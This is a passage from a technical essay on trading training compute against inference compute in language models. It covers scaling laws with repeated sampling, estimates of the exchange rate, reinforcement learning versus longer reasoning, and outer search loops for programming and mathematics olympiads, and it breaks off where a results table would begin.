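These experiments used existing models. A developer who knows that an outer loop will sample a model hundreds of times can also consider how to train the model for that use.

The usual guide is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. It predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

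$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to be trained on less data. The best balance is roughly 20 tokens per weight. This rule doesn't account for the compute used to run the model after training.

The Train-to-Test scaling laws in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* add the number of samples, $k$, and a separate budget for inference:

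$$6ND\le C_{\text{train}},\qquad 2Nk\le C_{\text{inf}}$$

The second budget applies to each token position in the answer, where $k$ samples need $k$ forward passes of about $2N$ operations each. More data and more samples always help in this model, so the best plan uses up both budgets, with $D=C_{\text{train}}/6N$ and $k=C_{\text{inf}}/2N$. A network half the size can therefore train on twice the data and draw twice as many samples within the same budgets.

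Whether that makes up for its smaller size depends on the constants. In one version of the law, the team measure loss as the negative logarithm of pass@k and give sampling its own term, $G/k^{\gamma}$. With the budgets put in, only $N$ remains to be chosen:

$$L(N)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{\beta}+G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

A larger network reduces the $A$ term but increases the other two, because it leaves room for less data and fewer samples. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best size:

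$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta B\left(\frac{6N}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{\beta}+\gamma G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Without the last term, this is Chinchilla's condition. The last term makes the right-hand side larger at every $N$, so the two sides are equal at a smaller network size, and the same training budget covers more data. Training a network on much more data than is optimal under Chinchilla's condition is called overtraining.

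A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly. It models the difficulty of the questions with a beta distribution, which avoids the error of working with the average. The optimal networks under this version are even smaller. The team fitted both versions to 85 existing models, then predicted the results of 21 overtrained models of their own. Both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic, with relative errors of 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second.

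The two recipes differ widely on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. At the largest training budget, the best overtrained model had 37 million weights and the Chinchilla-style model had 455 million. By the budget formulas, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens (3,100 per weight) and got 27 attempts at each question, while the larger one trained on about 9 billion tokens (21 per weight) and got two. The small model scored 49.9% and the larger one 27.3%.

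The overtrained network also scored higher on the other seven tasks, but those results are less convincing. In five of them the rival had 901 million weights and, by the same formulas, only about five training tokens per weight, too few even by the older rule. Some scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. The team calculated the scores from the probability each model gave to the correct text, without generating any answers. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, although the best networks were then somewhat less overtrained.

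All the networks had fewer than a billion weights, and the team's forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times larger than any they tested. The law also assumes a perfect verifier. Verifier errors would favour larger networks, because a model that is rarely right on a single try has a lower ceiling $a/s$.

Another obstacle is the supply of text. If 3,100 tokens per weight were also the right ratio for a training run of $10^{25}$ operations, the run would need about 72 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion under the older rule. Repeating text helps, but *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated tokens are worth less than fresh ones, which shifts the best balance back towards larger networks.

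Developers had begun to overtrain models before this theory existed, because a smaller model takes less compute to run even when it answers only once. Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that, under Chinchilla's law, developers could cut inference compute fivefold with no loss of performance by using about 16 times the training compute. Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B is an extreme example. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reports that it was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the number recommended under the Chinchilla rule.

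### When training makes sampling more valuable

Training and sampling are substitutes when more of one reduces the need for the other. They are complements when more of one makes the other more useful. The basic formula allows for both. After $k$ samples, one more adds

$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the chance of success, and this is largest when $p=1/(k+1)$. Below that point, training that raises $p$ makes the next sample more valuable. Above it, training makes the next sample less valuable, because the earlier ones have probably succeeded already.

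If each sample has a probability $p = 0.0001$ of answering a question correctly, going from one sample to 100 adds one percentage point to the chance of success. If training raises $p$ to 0.01, the extra 99 samples add 62 points. If it raises $p$ to 0.5, they add 50, but the first six samples already give a 98% chance. Training therefore makes a large number of samples worthwhile at first, then makes most of them unnecessary as $p$ rises further. A developer whose customers ask hard questions may therefore want more training and more sampling.

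*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified statistical model that can be solved exactly. In this model, the failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as a power of $k$, and more training data makes it fall faster, up to a limit set by the questions themselves. Levi advises putting resources into training until that limit is near, then into more attempts. The model is linear and assumes a perfect verifier, so it is better evidence for this order than for any particular amounts.

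Developers can also train a model specifically for repeated sampling. Ordinary training keeps pushing a success rate of 50% towards 90%, which gains almost nothing for a loop that draws 100 samples. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) weight each training example by how much it would improve the result after sampling. They tested this on the MATH problems with a model of 7 billion parameters. Training for 64 samples raised coverage at 64 samples from 59.8% to 67.6%, while accuracy on a single sample fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. This drop is small compared with its margin of error, but some loss is expected because the method puts less weight on questions that the model already tends to get right. The amount of training that sampling can replace therefore depends on what developers trained the model to do, as well as on how much compute they used.

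### Estimates of the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the exchange rate between training and inference compute in public test results. The rate matters because proposed AI regulations based on training compute would be easy to evade if developers could make up for less training with more inference. The analysis measures inference by the number of tokens a model writes, including its chain of thought. It doesn't cover repeated sampling, so the extra tokens mostly reflect longer reasoning.

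Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by estimated training compute and by tokens written, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year of model releases, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with about $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ operations. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens and the second 111,300. The first group therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, a gap of 1.16 orders of magnitude. This is a better figure to use than the article's 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which doesn't match its own token counts.

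The factor of 14 in tokens is also smaller when measured in compute, because a model trained with more compute usually uses more compute per token. If the tenfold increase in training compute went equally into network size and data, each token would take about three times as much compute, and the exchange rate would be between four and five. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which can make the difference in compute per token smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token. With that ratio, the exchange rate would be about ten.

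Even this range is uncertain, because the training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate. The comparison is also between different models, not between short and long answers from the same model. Models that produce more tokens tend to be newer and trained in long reasoning, and either could raise their scores. Some of the apparent effect of extra tokens may therefore come from better training.

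The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them together and each can reason at low or high effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service using software tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, though not consistently, and each estimate of how much a model gains from extra tokens is based on only two effort settings.

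This pattern fits the formula for the value of one more sample. On hard tasks, the smaller model succeeds too rarely for extra work to help much, while on easier ones the larger model has less room to improve. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks, but on SciCode the extra tokens widened the larger model's lead, which suggests the opposite.

Writing for Epoch AI in 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that on most language tasks, 10 to 100 times the inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training. They based this on several techniques, including pruning, which removes unimportant weights, and tree search in Hex. For repeated sampling, they used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its answers, it needed about 28 times the inference compute to make up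 for a tenfold cut in training. The factor of 14 from 2026 falls within their range, as would 25, and is close to the 15 that Jones measured in Hex. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the range is wide and the estimates concern different kinds of extra computation.

Villalobos and Atkinson thought much larger exchanges were possible where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. They estimated that using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. They had little confidence in this estimate because they had extended the AlphaCode curve over twice the range of the data, and because the gains from sampling had stopped on an easier set of mathematics problems. When AlphaCode could submit only a few answers, extra sampling could make up for only about a tenfold cut in training compute, so a developer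 could not apply the same exchange rate twice to make up for a hundredfold cut.

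## Reinforcement learning against longer reasoning

A developer can improve a reasoning model without enlarging its network, either by doing more reinforcement learning before release or by letting the model write more tokens per question. Reasoning models have improved through both at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. That earlier stage is pretraining, and it used to take nearly all of the training compute. In the usual method, the model then writes a group of answers to each practice problem, and a verifier scores them. If $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the training algorithm calculates

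$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. When every answer in the group is wrong, the scores don't differ and the problem teaches the model nothing. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the reasoning model of that name, gives typical settings. The team sampled 128 answers per problem and trained only on problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

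### What OpenAI's charts imply

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The charts plotted accuracy against the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference, and the points in both lay close to a straight line. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the slope was steeper for inference. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

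Ord puts the slope for reinforcement learning at almost exactly half the slope for inference. A gain that takes $x$ times the inference compute therefore takes about $x^2$ times the reinforcement learning compute, and going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. The rounded percentages give a slope slightly above half, which would lower the multiple from 10,000 to about 4,300. The compute axis is logarithmic, so small errors in reading the chart change the estimate by a large factor.

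Making up for a tenfold cut in reinforcement learning takes only about three times as many tokens. The estimates for training compute as a whole were around 14 or 15 times, so by this measure extra reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning.

Ord checked the pattern against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and its successor o3, on another version of AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. That gain is close to the predicted 60 points. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts.

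The last check is weaker. On GPQA Diamond and the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. That fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure. If GPT-5 had only three times as much, the same charts would imply a slope twice as steep. GPT-5 may also have improved for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning.

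### Gains that need both

Earlier that month, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had tried to separate the two contributions within a single model. The essay compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumes was its base. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and extended it back to the number of tokens the earlier model used. The gap between the line and the earlier model's score at that point is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length. Ord attributes the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

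| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the full gain took about 30 times as many tokens per question. The table is good evidence about who pays for the improvement, since most of it costs extra on every use, but weaker evidence about what caused it. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long chains of thought productively. The earlier Sonnet could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, so those points depend on both training compute and run-time compute.

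Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also mixed together during training. Microsoft AI limited answers to 8,000 tokens at the start and doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. This saved compute early on, when the model rarely needed long answers, but it means that a curve of accuracy against reinforcement learning partly measures the effect of longer reasoning.

The growth in answer length during training could explain the shallow slope. Suppose answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be at constant length. Whether this happened with o1 is unknown, but if it did, developers could improve the slope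 by controlling length.

Some developers already penalise long reasoning during training. Microsoft AI subtracted a length penalty from the reward, made it larger on problems the model usually solved, and dropped it for the final stage. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a similar penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, Meta's model first improved by reasoning for longer. Reinforcement learning then replaced some of that inference compute, as the model learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens. After that, the model lengthened its reasoning again and reached higher scores.

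### Why the early gains were cheap

Even at Ord's poor rate, reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because developers had done so little of it. If a developer has used $r$ times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

At $r=0.01$, Ord's illustration for o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by about 9%. Tripling the number of tokens on every question instead is far more expensive for a company with many users. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts $r$ at 0.0375 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, so a tenfold increase would have added about a third to the total. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement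 learning as for pretraining. At $r=1$, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump after GPT-5, and then estimated how much reinforcement learning would match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between successive early GPT models. Ord credits Jones's Hex experiments and Epoch AI's 2023 report with the finding that 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute. Squaring 1,000 then gives a million times as much reinforcement learning.

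The figure of 1,000 is higher than Jones's results imply. Jones's rate of 15 per tenfold step gives about 225 for a hundredfold step, and squaring that gives about 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's figure. The Hex results are also an odd basis for judging the value of pretraining, because Jones's players had no pretraining and learned through self-play, which is itself a form of reinforcement learning.

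In the Epoch AI report *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) gave a range of 10 to 100 per tenfold step. If that range held for two steps in a row, which their own AlphaCode results make doubtful, the combined range would be 100 to 10,000, and squaring it would give 10,000 to 100 million. The figure of a million is therefore little more than a guess. Ord's conclusion from it is more secure, because even another 10,000-fold increase is out of reach once reinforcement learning makes up half of training compute. But his conclusion assumes that the slope on OpenAI's charts stays the same.

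### Epoch AI's reply and newer measurements

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) questions that assumption. It accepts much of Ord's argument, including that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens. It also suggests that Ord understates the returns to inference, since the charts mostly leave out methods such as repeated sampling. But it calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and the slope may depend on details that outsiders can't see. It adds that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly, so the burden of long answers may not last.

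The missing numbers are the least serious of these problems. Ord's longer version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the o1 charts on which OpenAI had marked relative amounts of compute, and both axes do cover a factor of about 100. The shortage of data is more serious, because nearly all the data comes from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

Epoch AI's strongest point is about training methods. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to compare recipes for reinforcement learning, and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

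$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. Near the midpoint, each tenfold increase in compute adds about $0.58\,B\,(A-R_0)$. Both the ceiling and the steepness depended on the recipe. For example, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely matched the second half.

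According to Epoch AI, the best of these recipes had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If OpenAI has made a similar improvement since o1, 100 times the reinforcement learning would now help as much as 100 times the inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. But Khatri and colleagues worked with much less compute than OpenAI, and nobody outside the company knows how good o1's recipe was.

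The 2026 measurements show continued gains, but they track reinforcement learning alone, so they give no new ratio to inference. Microsoft AI reports accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training over thousands of steps, and Meta reports much the same for Muse Spark. A straight line is little help in locating the ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to 200 steps of training on a model with 14 billion weights, then trained for another 150. The straight line predicted the later scores better when the practice problems were all mathematics, but when they included programming, the scores began to flatten as the S-curve predicted.

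Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining changes the returns to reinforcement learning. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Within the range they tested, accuracy on the puzzles followed

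$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss after pretraining, $N$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute for reinforcement learning and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The slope $g$ increased with $T$, so models with more pretraining also learned faster from reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern in a model with a billion weights trained on mathematical text.

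So the slope on OpenAI's charts is specific to one base model as well as one recipe, and a better base model could make it steeper. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for their model with 20 million weights. That supports the large increases in reinforcement learning compute that developers have made since o1, although the biggest model in the chess experiments had only a billion weights.

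### New abilities or fewer samples

Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning lets models solve tasks that they could not solve before with any amount of inference compute. If so, no exchange rate between training and inference compute applies to those tasks. Researchers have disputed this since April 2025. The opposing view is that the base model can already solve these problems on rare occasions, and reinforcement learning makes it solve them often.

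The opposing view would make reinforcement learning a way of saving samples. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is a model that gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward $R$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their original proportions. An outer loop that samples the base model until a perfect verifier accepts an answer produces exactly the same distribution. If the base model is right with probability $p$, the loop needs $1/p$ samples on average, while the ideally trained model needs one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly treats the two as different ways of using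 compute to get the same result. The trained model also has the advantage of not needing a verifier when it answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted how many each solved at least once in $k$ samples. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 samples.

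Some of those successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

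A base model can overtake the trained model as the number of samples grows only if training has lowered the chance of solving some problems. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.05%. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 samples per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has a 12% chance of solving the harder one.

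Cheng and colleagues found a likely cause by comparing the methods a model used before and after training. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training favours methods that work on many practice problems, so the model can become less likely to solve a question that needs an unusual method. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method missing from the base model's 16 answers. These methods aren't necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 85% of the time.

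When Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples, the trained models usually solved fewer problems than the base models, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 samples from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding programming problems to the training data turned the decrease into an increase. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore common, but it depends on the model, the test and the training data.

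*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times and found that the model solved some of them during training but stopped solving others that it had solved before. Some of these changes would happen by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. More persuasively, in a second experiment, a model trained only on the hardest problems solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 samples than the base model did. The usual losses may therefore come from training too long on problems that the model has already mastered.

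Shen and colleagues tracked how training changed the probabilities of individual chess moves. If training only sharpened the model, making every likely move likelier by a single rule, one formula should convert the old probabilities into the new ones. The formula fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also brought correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but it strengthened wrong moves as well. Repeated sampling would easily find a move whose probability was just below 5% before training, so these results are stronger evidence against simple sharpening than for new ability.

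Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internals of a model with a billion weights at 13 points during its training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try, and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 tries. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activations, and these classifiers did not become more accurate as training went on. They conclude that the model had the knowledge all along. But the gain was small and the test fairly easy, so there was little new ability to detect.

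A new ability is also hard to distinguish from a rare success on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by multiplying the chances of getting each step right. A model that is right 80% of the time on each of 100 independent steps completes all of them about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 170. Training can therefore make a task practical that repeated sampling could not feasibly have solved, without adding anything new to any single step. This supports Epoch AI's claim in practice, even if the base model's chance was never exactly zero.

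Verifier errors strengthen the case for training. When a model is right this rarely, retrying it until an imperfect verifier accepts an answer would almost always return a wrong one. Reinforcement learning can raise the success rate on moderately hard practice problems, where right answers are common enough to learn from, and the improvement can carry over to harder problems.

For a developer who plans to run a search around the finished model, the lost problems matter more than the average score suggests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model stop solving problems it used to solve only occasionally, which are the ones where repeated attempts help most. In the chess experiments, more reinforcement learning reliably improved single answers, but for the larger models it barely changed the share of puzzles solved within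 16 attempts. By that measure, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved on both measures during training, though the figures for 16 attempts come from problems the model was trained on.

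## Hand-built search against trained reasoning on the same tasks

Many outer loops test and revise a model's work, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to do this itself. OpenAI compared the two approaches on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest sets six problems worth 100 points each and divides each problem into subtasks, such as versions with smaller inputs. Contestants keep their best result on each subtask but may submit only 50 programs per problem, so a system that writes thousands of programs has to choose which ones to submit.

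### OpenAI's two systems

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes o1-ioi, the system that OpenAI ran at the contest. The team continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and wrote an outer loop around the resulting model, similar to AlphaCode's.

The loop first split each problem into its subtasks and wrote a separate problem statement for each. It then drew 10,000 programs from the model for each subtask (another passage in the paper gives 10,000 per problem). To compare the programs without the right answers, it had the model write generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The loop kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. Once it had 256 inputs, it ran every program on all of them and put two programs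 in the same cluster if their outputs always matched, even if their code differed.

The loop then scored each program with a learned model and took off points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests in the problem statement. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The loop cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster. After solving a subtask, the loop could discard programs for any harder subtask that included the solved one if their outputs disagreed with the known solution.

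| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | hand-built procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | most compute used, from 1,024 | 50 | 395.64 |

The hand-built procedure scored 57 points more than random choice. Perfect selection from the full set of programs would have scored 362 points, about 206 more than random choice, so the procedure achieved little more than a quarter of the possible gain. The gold medal threshold was about 360 points.

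OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next reasoning model, without splitting them into subtasks or clustering the programs it wrote. The team sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute. These scored higher than the best possible selection from o1-ioi's programs would have.

o3 did some of the loop's work in its chain of thought. When a program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then ran both on small inputs and compared the results. It developed this check during reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it.

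On Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the participants, the extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the example tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the old loop raised it to 2214. Running the example tests, which o3 does for itself, therefore accounted for 70% of the loop's gain. An early version of o3 reached 2724.

It is unknown how much of o3's lead came from checking its own work. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. Knowing more algorithms would also have raised its score. The paper gives no result for o3 inside the old loop, so the loop might still have added points. o3 also still used an outer loop, because choosing 50 programs from 1,024 is repeated sampling with a very simple selection rule.

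### Nvidia puts a loop back

In October 2025, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia built GenCluster, a loop much like OpenAI's, around gpt-oss-120b, which was already a reasoning model (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). GenCluster generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad and clustered them by their outputs, but it ranked the clusters by tournament. The program with the longest reasoning in each cluster played about ten matches against programs from other clusters. The language model judged the matches, and clusters with more wins ranked higher.

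GenCluster scored 446.75, just above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. Choosing at random from the same programs scored 300, and choosing those with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done with o3, scored 277. Choosing by length probably worked for o3 because so many of its programs were good. Ranking clusters by size was no better than random choice, since the most common answer to problems this hard is often wrong. The 5,000-sample results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but GenCluster's 147-point gain over random choice is unlikely to be luck.

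The loop's success still depended on the model. Samadi and colleagues tested four open models, and even with unlimited submissions, only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold. The loop also used a lot of compute, with about 7.3 billion tokens for writing the programs and as many again for the tournament. OpenAI's own system scored 533 at the same olympiad, but the company did not disclose its method or compute, so we can't tell whether training had made such a loop unnecessary.

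A later Nvidia project separates training from search more clearly. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained for programming contests. Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, and Ultra uses 55 billion of 550 billion. Both learned by distillation from a stronger model, and Nano then had a short period of reinforcement learning.

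Their loop, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem, and the loop picks ten that differ from one another. It starts with one program in a set $C$ and repeatedly adds

$$c_{\text{next}}\in\arg\max_{c\notin C}\;\min_{z\in C}\,\bigl[1-\text{sim}(c,z)\bigr]$$

where $\text{sim}(c,z)$ measures how similar two programs are. In other words, it adds the program that is least like its nearest neighbour in the set. These programs become the centres of clusters, and the loop submits one program from each cluster. The contest's grader returns a score for every subtask. The next prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs, so the model can keep what works and concentrate on the points still missing.

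| Model, on IOI 2025 | One program | 200 programs, all graded | GenCorrect, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 | |
| Nano after | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra before contest training | 273 | | |
| Ultra after | 304 | 505 | 502 |

For Nano, training replaced a great deal of search. One program per problem from the trained model scored higher than 200 from the original, even when the best of the 200 was chosen using the contest's own tests. Generating 200 programs per problem instead of one raised the trained model's score by 170 points and the original's by 142, so training also increased the gain from search. Distillation accounted for 150 of the 161 points that training added to the single-program score, and reinforcement learning for the other 11.

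GenCorrect wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 50, and it did about as well as 200 programs with no limit on submissions (last two columns). Much of its value therefore lay in overcoming the submission limit. Ultra gained more than Nano from the later rounds, going from 17 points behind after the first round to 34 ahead after the fifth. These gains combine the effects of the feedback and 40 more submissions. In another contest, where the judges report only whether a program passes, each model improved by less than one problem out of twelve.

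GenCorrect needs less hand-written structure than GenCluster. It presents all the subtasks together and lets the model select which to work on. For the six problems of 2025, that meant generating at most 6,000 programs, compared with 195,000 for GenCluster, although the models also differed.

In 2026 the team ran Ultra live during the olympiad, as an unofficial entry under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. To fit more search into the time available, the team stored the model's weights at lower precision, which let it write 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score for a single program on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They also added a more elaborate final round, with 1,000 programs and test inputs written by the model. Five later runs without that round scored between 495 and 546, with an average 14 points below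 the live score, so there is little evidence that the round helped.

### From formal search to written proofs

The AI systems used on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems went through a similar change. The IMO also has six problems, worth seven points each, but contestants write proofs, so a correct final answer is not enough. In 2024 the leading AI system was AlphaProof, a search program that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

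AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each move is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, while a tree search tries them out. Some tactics split a goal into several, and a proof has to settle all of them. AlphaProof scores such a position by its longest branch, which favours dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

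Training reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. DeepMind trained it on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly a million problems written in ordinary language. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with far more search.

For harder problems, DeepMind added test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains the network on them before trying the original again. This counts as training compute, but an operator has to pay for it again with every new problem. The results on past olympiad problems, with geometry left out, were:

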